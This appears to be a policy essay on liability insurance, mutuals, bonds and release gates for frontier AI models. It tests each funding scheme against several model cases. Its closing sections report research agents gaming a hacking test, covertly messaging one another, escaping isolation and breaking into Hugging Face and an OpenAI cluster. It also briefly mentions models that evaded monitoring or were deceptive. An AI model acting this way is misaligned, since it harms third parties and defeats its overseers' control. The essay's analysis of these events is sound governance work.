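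Published test scores are a poor basis for pricing a frontier model. Gallagher Re points out that the standard benchmarks measure how well a model performs, not how it behaves when something goes wrong, and that developers increasingly train models on the benchmark material itself. Many top models also score so close to the maximum that an underwriter can't use the scores to tell them apart. For example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on a common programming test. The scores also don't show whether a failure would affect one customer or all of them.

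A rule that makes insurance a condition of release might favour less careful developers. A developer that restricts access to a dangerous model as a precaution could find it harder to insure than a model that anybody can try.

A developer could avoid this by giving underwriters confidential access, or by paying an independent laboratory to test the model for them. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and found that it performed strongly on offensive hacking tasks, and that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well. An insurer that read those results might reasonably conclude that restricting Mythos had not removed the danger, since criminals could use GPT-5.5.

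### The record of cyber insurance

Insurers have faced a similar problem with hacking. They have sold insurance against it for more than two decades, and there is much debate about whether this has made anyone safer.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that it mostly has not. They give several reasons:

- Companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data, so insurers lacked reliable figures on how often attacks happened and what they cost.
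- Insurers judged a customer's security by questionnaires, which often missed whether it had set up its safeguards properly.
- They set most premiums by the customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.
- They had little evidence on which safeguards worked. The lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes kept the findings off the record, in case the findings helped someone sue.

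Cyber insurers struggled even to price their policies. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risk to be at least as hard to price, partly because a victim may never find out that an attacker used AI. The hospital network and its insurer might know that someone had shut down the computers but never learn which model had helped, so the attack would not appear in the developer's claims record.

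They therefore expect insurers to help AI companies limit their liability, for instance by hiring lawyers early, without making the models much safer. They prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents, as California's SB 53 does, because insurers and regulators could both use the data.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues instead that insurers should demand good AI risk management rather than exclude AI from coverage. It argues that insurers' requirements improved cybersecurity across many companies, but gives no figures to support this.

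Trout and colleagues cite two findings that fit the idea that good insurers make their customers safer. In a German survey, losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the whole economy. The American insurers with the lowest claims relative to premiums also did much better than their rivals during the ransomware surge. But businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and an insurer can keep its claims low by turning away risky customers without making them any safer.

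The stronger reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that AI insurers know what went wrong with cyber insurance and could set up proper checks from the start. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify how companies manage their AI, and that a federal agency collect incident reports. Trout and colleagues add that much of the data on AI failures, such as how often a model's output contains made-up facts, is less sensitive than data on hacking, so companies have less reason to hide it.

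It is doubtful that insurers will check a frontier model closely. Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and customers pressed cyber insurers to keep their checks light, and that many insurers complied to avoid losing business. Trout and colleagues agree that competition discourages insurers from sharing data and setting strict standards, and expect this to continue unless the industry decides otherwise. Requiring liability to be assigned before release would give insurers many more reasons to check a model, but it would also give developers a reason to look for the insurer that checked least. An insurer would still have to pay if it were wrong, unlike Ball's certifiers.

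Even with better checks, insurance would leave some losses uncovered. Trout and colleagues report that businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses from an average breach. At that rate, a cyber policy would pay the hospital network about $108 million of its $384 million loss.

### What a refusal tells a regulator

An insurer may refuse to cover a model because the risk is hard to estimate, so a refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model is dangerous. Insurers often cover dangerous things, such as rocket launches, if they can estimate the risk and charge enough for it. Suppose underwriters are confident that one model has a 10% chance each year of causing a $300 million loss. The expected annual loss is $30 million, and an insurer might offer a policy for $45 million. For a second model, the chance might be 10% or 0.01%, and nobody can tell which. The insurer may well refuse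 to cover the second model, even though it could be a thousand times safer than the first.

An offer of cover is equally ambiguous. An insurer with a $300 million limit pays $300 million whether the attack costs $400 million or $16 billion, provided the policy counts it as one occurrence. Its premium therefore doesn't reflect how far losses could exceed that limit, so a regulator worried about catastrophes would learn very little from the price of a small policy.

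The useful information is in the insurer's reasons:

| Reason for refusing | What it suggests about the model | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards failed the insurer's tests | It is dangerous | Better safeguards |
| Underwriters had no access to the model | Nothing either way | Confidential access, or an independent test |
| Estimates of the risk vary too widely | Nobody can measure the danger yet | More testing and incident data |
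| The worst loss exceeds the insurer's capital | It could do great harm, perhaps very rarely | A lower limit, or money from elsewhere |
| The insurer already covers too many of the model's users | It is popular | A different insurer |

For now, most refusals are probably due more to limits on measurement and capital than to a model failing tests. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". The Lloyd's Market Association noted that most answers to its 2025 survey of the London market were based on opinion instead of data. The exclusions that regulators approved in 2026 apply to whole categories of AI, so they don't reflect a judgement about any particular model.

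A regulator could require every insurer that declines to cover a frontier model to explain why in writing and disclose what tests it ran. A refusal after thorough testing would be a good reason to delay the release. If the insurer had never had access to the model, the regulator should first order the developer to let someone test it.

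## Funding losses larger than any insurance policy

An insurer stops paying at the policy's limit, however thoroughly it has tested the model, and victims bear any losses above the limit that the developer can't pay. This shortfall also affects how careful the developer is before anything goes wrong.

### Why a company ignores losses it cannot pay

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected cost to society is 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million a year. The developer has $5 billion in assets, so it can't lose more than that, even if a court orders it to pay for everything. If p is the yearly chance of the disaster, L is the loss and A is the developer's assets, the developer's own expected cost is p multiplied by the smaller of L and A:

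p × min(L, A) = 0.1% × $5 billion = $5 million a year.

The developer therefore faces a twentieth of the cost it imposes on everyone else. If a safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster, society would gain $50 million a year and the developer would gain $2.5 million. A developer that cared only about money would reject the safeguard if it cost $3 million a year.

A developer with $500 billion in assets would face the full $100 million. Trout found in mid-2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He concluded that those four could survive a $20 billion bill, which is about the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company, but that many start-ups probably couldn't. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might need their investors to put in more money.

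The start-ups' figures are now out of date, and Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public. But a high share price is a poor substitute for cash, because a disaster that bankrupts a developer's victims would probably make the developer's share price collapse too.

Compulsory insurance narrows the gap. If the developer had to buy $2 billion of cover, an insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge at least 0.1% × $2 billion = $2 million a year for this disaster. The developer's expected cost would rise from $5 million to $7 million, still far below $100 million. The developer would pay the premium even in years without a disaster, and could lower it by becoming safer. Trout cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies with few assets take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

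### When insurance makes a developer safer

Insured companies tend to take less care, a problem called moral hazard. In an analysis published in December 2025, Trout argues that an insurer's inspections, conditions and discounts can more than make up for this only if something has already made a company too careless.

To his surprise, he concluded that a lack of assets was not the main problem in frontier AI. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

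Trout thinks the race for customers matters more. Competition pushes developers to fix many everyday faults, such as models making up facts, because customers prefer more reliable models. But developers gain very little business by preventing a disaster that no customer has ever seen. Safety research also benefits rivals who paid nothing for it, and one developer's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

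An insurer that covers every frontier developer could profit from safety research that each of them neglects. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), an article on LawAI's website, compares it to a fire insurer. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. A company that insures the entire neighbourhood saves money on all the houses, so it has more reason to pay for the work.

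Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but he completed the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it.

### Two ways to write the mandate

Trout compares two laws that would make AI companies buy insurance:

| | Weaker mandate | Trout's preferred mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms | A wide range, many of them small | Specific catastrophic harms |
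| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude many threats | No exclusions for the main threats, such as critical infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
| Who can sell it | Almost any insurer | Insurers with high financial ratings, and no pure captives |

Trout expects insurers to compete for business under the weaker mandate but put little effort into studying the risk. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, so the mandate would not cover the losses that developers have the least reason to prevent.

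The largest companies would probably meet the weaker mandate with a *pure captive*, an insurer that a company owns and that covers only that company. A captive with $2 billion in funds could pay victims as reliably as any other insurer, so it might satisfy a rule that only required funding. But nobody outside the company would check its models. Trout also worries that captives would leave smaller developers uninsured, because they couldn't afford to insure themselves and might not find another insurer.

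A legislature that cared mainly about compensation might reasonably accept a captive insurer or require developers to hold enough assets. Trout notes that economists disagree about whether asset requirements or compulsory insurance work better against judgment-proof companies. Asset requirements may work better if a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance if it mainly controls how severe the accident is. A frontier developer has some control over both.

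Under Trout's preferred mandate, a $2 billion policy could cover the whole $400 million loss in the hospital case if the law listed attacks on hospitals among the harms to insure. If the attack spread to 40 hospital networks and cost $16 billion, the policy would cover an eighth of the loss.

Liability insurance covers only what the policyholder owes, so the policy would pay nothing if the developer wasn't liable. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to its suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. If developers escape liability because of a gap in the law, a liability shield or weak enforcement, premiums no longer reflect the harm their models do. A developer with a broad shield could probably buy a $2 billion policy cheaply, because its insurer would expect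 few claims. Victims would still get nothing, even though a regulator would see that the developer had a large policy.

An insurer's incentives also depend on the type of liability. Trout warns that under negligence law, an insurer with a monopoly might try to keep safety standards low, because one developer's better precaution would make the insurer's other customers look careless. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the developer was careless, so it has more reason to want better precautions.

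### Getting cover when nobody will sell it

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of roughly 6–10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail at coverage limits well below $2 billion, probably not far above $500 million.

At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18–30 million a year. If the chance of a disaster really was 0.1% a year, expected claims would be $300,000 a year, and almost all of the premium would pay for the insurer's uncertainty, capital and profit. A premium that high would discourage releases, but it would encourage safety only if the insurer charged less for safer models.

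If the law required $2 billion of cover before release and nobody sold it, no developer could release a frontier model, however safe it was. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory in the quest to deliver safe and secure AI". People who want to halt development might disagree, but a halt that depended on insurers' finances could end as soon as insurers raised more capital, even if the models were just as dangerous.

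Trout proposes two remedies. He prefers an industry *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own. A mutual returns any surplus to its members, so their cover should cost less over time. Members could also lend it engineers who understand the models. The other remedy is a *joint underwriting association*, through which the government would force insurance companies to cover the risk together. Trout expects this to cost developers more and to produce less safety research, so he would use the threat of it to push developers into forming a mutual.

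Dattani, Trout and a colleague at their company develop the idea in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and ill-equipped to manage frontier AI, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers instead of expert investigations into what went wrong.

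Mutuals have a good record of reducing risk. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* gives the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. It encouraged people to build with brick and helped improve firefighters' equipment. Trout and colleagues consider a more recent mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, critical to the nuclear industry's success at regulating itself.

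A mutual of frontier developers would be far less diversified than one that insures a city's houses. If it had five equal members, a $2 billion claim would cost each $400 million. If the members used similar safeguards, a new way to bypass those safeguards might work on several of their models in the same week. Trout and colleagues don't expect outside insurers to supply most of the money, so much of the risk would stay within the AI industry.

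A mutual could also let established developers decide who may compete with them. If developers needed insurance to release a frontier model, and only the mutual sold it, the mutual could keep a newcomer out by refusing coverage. A law that relied on a mutual would need to make the mutual accept any developer that met published standards, and to let rejected applicants appeal.

### Money from rivals, investors and taxpayers

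Other proposals would find the money elsewhere. The sources differ in who bears the loss, when they pay and what incentive the developer still has to be careful:

| Source | Who bears the loss | When they pay | What keeps the developer careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | All the members | Before a disaster, and perhaps again afterwards | Premiums, inspections and pressure from other members |
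| Joint underwriting | Insurance companies | After a disaster, from money they already hold | Premiums and policy conditions |
| Shared residual liability | Rival developers | After the developer at fault runs out of money | Fear of bankruptcy, and pressure from rivals |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Before a disaster | Yearly payments, if they rise with the risk |
| Federal backstop | Taxpayers | After the private money runs out | Losses in the private layers, and any conditions that the government sets |

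Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that other frontier AI firms cover any damages the developer at fault can't pay. He modelled this on the state associations that pay a bankrupt insurer's customers with money from other insurers. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

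If the attack on 40 hospital networks cost $16 billion, a developer with a $2 billion policy and $5 billion in assets could pay $7 billion. Its rivals would owe the other $9 billion, so a rival with a 40% share would pay $3.6 billion.

In the $100 billion example, the rivals would together face an expected cost of $95 million a year (0.1% × $95 billion). The industry would then bear the whole expected loss, as long as the rivals could pay, but the developer that ran the risk would still bear only $5 million of it. The scheme would therefore work only if rivals could make that developer more careful. Friedman expects them to agree on audits and shared safety tools, and suggests an exemption from competition law to allow this.

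Friedman's formula uses computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size better than how careful it is. A developer that doubled its spending on safeguards might owe just as much as before. Including test results would be fairer, though they are much harder to compare.

He also considers whether developers would take more risks if their rivals had to pay. He mainly answers that rivals should pay only after the developer at fault has run out of money. He can imagine exceptions, such as when the developer is close to a breakthrough in safety and its bankruptcy would hand its staff and technology to someone less scrupulous. Rivals could then pay earlier and treat the money as a loan. Like Weil and Arnold, he accepts that the scheme depends on the underlying law, since rivals have little to fear if courts rarely hold anyone liable.

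*Catastrophe bonds* would bring in money from outside the AI and insurance industries. Investors deposit money with a separate company, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a specified kind of disaster happens, some or all of the deposit goes towards compensation. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, estimate that investors in the bonds would expect to lose about 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top, so a developer would pay 10–14% of the amount covered each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise between $350 million and $500 million. That would roughly cover one attack like the one in the hospital case, but at most 0.5% of the losses from a $100 billion disaster. Reti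 and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

The bond has to specify what counts as a disaster. If it pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. If it pays after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorized access to more than a set amount of resources, the money arrives quickly, but the bond may not cover the disaster that happens. For example, it would pay nothing for an attack that shut down hospitals without taking over extra computers. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two, so that the money goes into escrow after a measurable event and a court later confirms who is liable.

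They would also tie each developer's fee to a public index of its safety, so that safer developers would pay less. Nobody has built such an index yet. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds could replace an insurer's checks on developers, because investors know far less about the models than developers do. Investors might also want extra compensation because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares at the same time.

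The last source of funding is the government. CSIS proposes a federal backstop similar to the layered cover for nuclear reactors, in which taxpayers would pay only after the developer's own cover and an industry pool had run out. It argues that developers and insurers would still have money at stake. Trout and colleagues add that the government could demand security measures or charge premiums in return for the backstop.

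A backstop might also keep insurance available after a disaster. Trout and colleagues describe how insurers began excluding terrorism after the September 11 attacks. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance terms in their bank loans, which grounded flights and halted major construction projects. If AI developers needed insurance to release a model, one developer's disaster could similarly lead insurers to withdraw coverage, stopping every developer's releases.

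CSIS recommends that Congress define in advance which disasters qualify, how large the losses must be and which official decides. It cites as a warning the dispute over whether Merck's insurers could treat the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as an act of war. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and the parties did not settle until January 2024.

CSIS also argues that the backstop will cost nothing if insurers manage without it. There would be no payouts in that case, but the promise of them can still make developers less careful. CSIS cites a warning from Trout and colleagues that the federal scheme for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy, with some evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking.

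Congress also can't easily choose the size of a backstop without data on losses, as CSIS admits. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests that the government make insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it has done for terrorist attacks. Trout's case studies give this idea some support. Insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they knew about but couldn't measure, and badly with ones they hadn't considered, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

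### Deposits that a developer can earn back

Assurance bonds are meant for projects whose harms nobody can list at the start. In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (1990), Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed that a company planning such a project first deposit enough money to cover the largest damage regulators thought it might do. The deposit would earn interest. The company would get part of it back as evidence showed the likely damage was smaller, and would lose money if the damage happened. Unlike a catastrophe bond, an assurance bond puts the company's own money at risk.

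Negligence law can discourage a developer from looking for dangers, but under an assurance bond, uncertainty about those dangers costs the developer money. Suppose a developer deposits $2 billion, which earns 4% a year but could earn 10% if invested in the developer's own business. The deposit costs it the 6% difference, or $120 million a year. If it could prove that the worst plausible loss was only $500 million, it would get $1.5 billion back and save $90 million a year, so it would have a good reason to pay for tests.

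The deposit also deals with judgment-proof companies, which can't pay the damages they owe, because the money is set aside before any harm occurs. But a company with $5 billion can't deposit $100 billion. Requiring a deposit equal to the largest possible loss from a frontier model would in effect ban it. With a smaller deposit, the company might still be unable to pay for losses above that amount. The regulator also needs clear rules for returning the money, or it could keep delaying the refund by asking for one more test.

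Assurance bonds were proposed for environmental damage, where a regulator can often inspect the site to see whether the pollution has stopped. A developer would find it much harder to prove that nobody will ever discover a dangerous use for its model.

### Changing the sum during a staged release

A regulator could require less funding at first and more as access widens, so that the developer doesn't have to cover every possible use on the first day. It might require $200 million while 50 approved companies try the model, $1 billion when customers with verified identities get access, and $3 billion before the model opens to everyone. Trout suggests something similar for smaller developers, whose required cover could depend on their level of activity.

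The regulator could also change the sums in response to evidence. If independent testers removed the model's safeguards and it still couldn't break into a hospital's network, the regulator might reduce the final sum to $2 billion. If monitoring showed that customers had already used the model to break into several small clinics, the regulator might raise the sum to $5 billion. A developer that couldn't find the extra money would have to return to the previous stage.

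A trial period without a disaster should not reduce the sum by much. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 5% yearly chance of causing a disaster. After six months without one, the probability that the model has the higher risk falls only from 50% to about 49.4%, because even a model with a 5% yearly risk will usually go six months without a disaster. The regulator would learn more from near misses, blocked attacks and deliberate attempts to break the safeguards.

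This arrangement gives developers a reason to hide incidents, since each one they report could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator would need independent access to their records and a penalty for concealment larger than the amount developers could save by it. It would also have to expect trouble raising the sum after a serious incident, when lenders and insurers would be least willing to help.

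### Losses that no fund can cover

Some disasters would exhaust all of these sources. Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, while Trout puts the capital behind all American property and liability insurance at about $1.1 trillion. If someone used AI to cause a pandemic as bad as COVID-19, the government could borrow to help the victims, but taxpayers, most of them victims themselves, would have to repay the debt.

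If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to pay compensation. A developer's expected legal bill for causing human extinction is therefore zero, however large its assets and however strict the law. Trout accepts that insurers can't cover this risk, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to make extinction less likely too, to the extent that the two have common causes. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon might reduce both risks.

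Trout also suggests that the government could charge developers premiums for disasters that private insurers can't cover, and spend the money on safety. For extinction, the premium would work as a tax on risk, with no payout. Developers would have a reason to reduce the risk if doing so lowered their tax, but someone would first have to estimate the probability of extinction.

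## Applying the rule to actual releases

Once a regulator knows who should pay and where the money would come from, it still has to decide whether a particular model may be released. The answer depends on how much the rule demands, and three versions of the release gate give quite different results:

- The *named-payer gate* lets a developer release a model once a law or binding contract names someone, other than the victims or a criminal, who must pay for the harm it causes.
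- The *$2 billion gate* also requires that payer to hold $2 billion in insurance or assets, which is roughly the minimum cover that Trout proposes for frontier developers.
- The *full-insurance gate* requires outside insurers to cover the whole plausible loss. An insurer that belongs to the developer, or to a group of developers, doesn't count.

The promise to pay has to be legally binding. In September 2026, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call. A victim could not sue anyone for breaking such a commitment.

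For the comparison below, suppose the law makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, including harm from customers' crimes, and the regulator puts the plausible loss from a frontier model at $100 billion. "Delay" means the developer could realistically meet the condition with more time, and "block" means it could not.

| Model | Named-payer gate | $2 billion gate | Full-insurance gate |
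|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial model, sold through an interface | Release: the law names its developer | Release: the developer has the assets | Block: insurers won't sell enough cover |
| Claude Mythos Preview, for vetted users only | Release: the law names Anthropic | Release: Anthropic has the assets | Block: too little cover, and insurers struggle to test the model |
| GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from China | Release: the law names its developer, though victims may never collect | Block: the developer has little reason to put $2 billion within reach of foreign courts | Block: too little cover for a model that nobody can recall |
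| A small firm's fine-tuned version of another company's model | Release: the law names the firm or the original developer | Delay: until the original developer agrees to cover it | Block: the original model's risks remain |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved | Release: the law names OpenAI | Release: OpenAI has the assets | Block: insurers won't sell enough cover |

The full-insurance gate amounts to a ban on frontier models. Trout estimates that commercial insurers cover at most about $20 billion for any one company, a fifth of the plausible loss, and OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million. The ban would have forced the stranger in the hospital case to find another model. But it would block developers regardless of their safeguards, so none could get a model released sooner by making it safer. The easiest way for a developer to pass would be to dispute the estimate of plausible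 loss. If it persuaded the regulator that its model could plausibly cause only $300 million of harm, the model might pass without any change to its safeguards.

### A commercial model behind an interface

For a leading commercial model, the $2 billion requirement mostly tests the developer's wealth. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, so a top developer can evidently pay sums of this size without insurance. A start-up with a safer model but only $50 million would have to wait to release it.

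Victims would still be better off. The developer in the hospital case would have to show before release that it had $1.7 billion on top of its insurance, so it would have enough to pay the victims in full. The regulator could also order the developer to switch the model off if its funds later fell below $2 billion.

A developer could cheat by showing the regulator the same $2 billion for each of its models, or by counting money it already owes to someone else. The rule would therefore have to require the developer to set aside money for victims that it can't spend on other debts. The developer might also try to avoid the regulator's check by calling every new model an update to an old one. The regulator could respond by repeating the check whenever a model became much better at dangerous tasks, whatever the developer called it.

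The named-payer gate is far easier to evade. A developer could create a subsidiary with almost no assets and have it release the model, which would make the subsidiary the named payer under the law.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This gave the partners a chance to fix flaws before criminals could use the model to find them. That head start is valuable because the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, according to data from the broker Gallagher Re cited by Risk & Insurance.

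None of the gates would reward Anthropic for restricting access to the model. The named-payer gate and the $2 billion gate have the same result whether 50 partners or 50 million people can use it. The full-insurance gate might even penalise the restriction, because it makes the model harder for insurers to price. The $2 billion gate would be fairer if the required sum rose in stages as more people got access.

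Blocking Mythos would probably not have kept its abilities from criminals for long, because GPT-5.5, a comparable model, was already public. Gallagher Re also estimates that Chinese developers are roughly six months behind American ones.

Developers could also use limited access to avoid the rule. If the law defined release as offering a model to the general public, a developer could sell access to thousands of customers after nominal vetting, and the model would not count as released. A better definition would cover any use by people outside the company.

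### An open-weight model from abroad

GLM-5.3 comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. Another country could make Z.ai liable by law, but victims there might win in court and still collect nothing because the company's assets are in China. A regulator that refused to approve the model could not stop people from downloading it from a foreign server, because a download passes through no checkpoint comparable to a port, where authorities can turn away an uninsured tanker.

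The regulator could apply the rule to local companies that host the model or sell services based on it. Most of them would presumably comply, but the stranger in the hospital case would not, so the rule would take the model away from careful users and not from criminals. If the stranger had run GLM-5.3 on their own computer, the hospital network would have had no deployer to sue and no developer it could reach in court.

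Losing such models could also weaken security. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated an attack on its servers in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the commercial models the company first tried blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model, on its own computers, which also kept the compromised credentials inside the company.

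Insurance could be a misleading guide to the danger of a foreign model. CSIS reports that China's government has announced measures to make AI insurance more available and affordable for businesses so that they adopt AI faster. If a state-backed insurer covered GLM-5.3 for that reason, the model might come closer to passing the full-insurance gate than a safer American rival.

American developers could exploit the gap too, for example by publishing weights through a foreign affiliate. Even if a court could reach the affiliate, its liability might have expired, because the ARCH Act's open-weight clause covers only five years.

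A compensation fund may be the best that a single country can offer victims of these models. Many countries compensate people injured by uninsured drivers from a fund that motor insurers pay into, and local AI companies could finance a similar one. The companies would object, with some justification, to paying for a foreign competitor's mistakes, and the fund would give Z.ai no reason to be more careful.

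### A small firm's fine-tuned version

Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets fine-tunes another company's model to sort dentists' invoices. A rival of the same size fine-tunes the same model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The rival's version is far more dangerous, but the named-payer gate would allow both releases, and the $2 billion gate would block both until someone richer agreed to cover the firms.

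The result depends heavily on which company the law treats as the developer. Vietnam's definition includes a firm that controls the fine-tuning, while the ARCH Act leaves liability with the frontier developer. If the deployer in the hospital case had fine-tuned the model and the law had named only that company, the named-payer gate would have let the deployer release its version, and the victims would have collected $5 million of their $400 million.

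It makes more sense for the original developer's cover to extend to fine-tuned versions, because small firms will never have $2 billion. When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, the developer can test the results. It would have good reason to approve the invoice sorter and reject the version without refusals, so whether a version could be released would begin to depend on how dangerous it was. But the developer could also reject a harmless product that competed with its own. It would have no such control over firms that fine-tuned downloaded weights.

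A large company might pay a tiny independent firm to do risky fine-tuning so that victims couldn't collect damages from the large company. A rule based on ownership wouldn't cover this arrangement, so the law would have to apply to anyone who commissions the work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after *alignment tests*, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model fell short of the company's standards, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

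This is the most awkward case for a gate based on money. OpenAI judged the model unfit for release, yet it would have passed the named-payer gate and the $2 billion gate as easily as any other OpenAI product. The full-insurance gate would have blocked it, but only because that gate blocks every frontier model.

The $2 billion gate would be more useful here if it accepted only outside insurance. OpenAI would then have had to show its test results to an underwriter, who might have refused cover or demanded changes. But if nobody sold that much cover, the stricter gate would also stop the good models. A developer could also avoid bad results by not running the tests, unless the insurer ran its own.

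OpenAI held the model back voluntarily, and its standards allow some risk. It had launched the first Astra model earlier in September, although that model could sometimes evade human monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). A funding rule therefore needs a separate safety check, such as the power senators have proposed to block models.

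The US government already has some influence over releases. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI was seeking the government's approval to release its most powerful model. CSIS notes that the Trump administration has also used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Neither government approval nor export controls give victims anyone to claim compensation from.

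### The break-in at Hugging Face

A model can also cause harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June, OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't intend to release. OpenAI calls the model mainly responsible for the break-in Internal Model 1. Many copies of it ran at once as separate agents, and most were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

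In May the agents found a way to leave one another messages on an internal software service, and then a way to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity late that month, but the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity caused the service to fail. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents were online and messaging one another again.

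The test was meant to measure how well the models could hack. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its public products, to find the limits of what the models could do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. The agents went looking for answers on other companies' computers. They first took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its servers over the weekend of 11 and 12 July.

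Some agents concluded that this was unethical and refused to join in. Another stopped because it had no authority to attack a real company, but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO".

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know which model was responsible.

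By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. Unusual activity there set off an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and it told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the main model as "pre-release". A week later it added that the model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part and had copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

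OpenAI accepts that the incident "should never have occurred". It found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running during the test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, highlights the missed warnings in late May. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that doesn't include the May warnings.

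### Why a release gate would have missed it

All three gates would have missed the break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release Internal Model 1. Constantin points out that European rules may not cover the model either.

A regulator that checks a model at release may also be checking its safest version. OpenAI found that a model can be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same hacking test when it runs with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT than when it runs without them. A regulator that examined only the public version would therefore learn little about the laboratory version.

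A release gate might even lead to more incidents of this kind. A regulator or insurer that wants to know whether a model can attack a hospital will ask for hacking tests, and this break-in happened during one. The cover would therefore have to start before testing.

Nuclear law is a suitable model because operators insure a reactor for as long as they hold a licence. AI developers could insure everything they do with frontier models, including training, just as participants in Russia's sandboxes must insure their tests.

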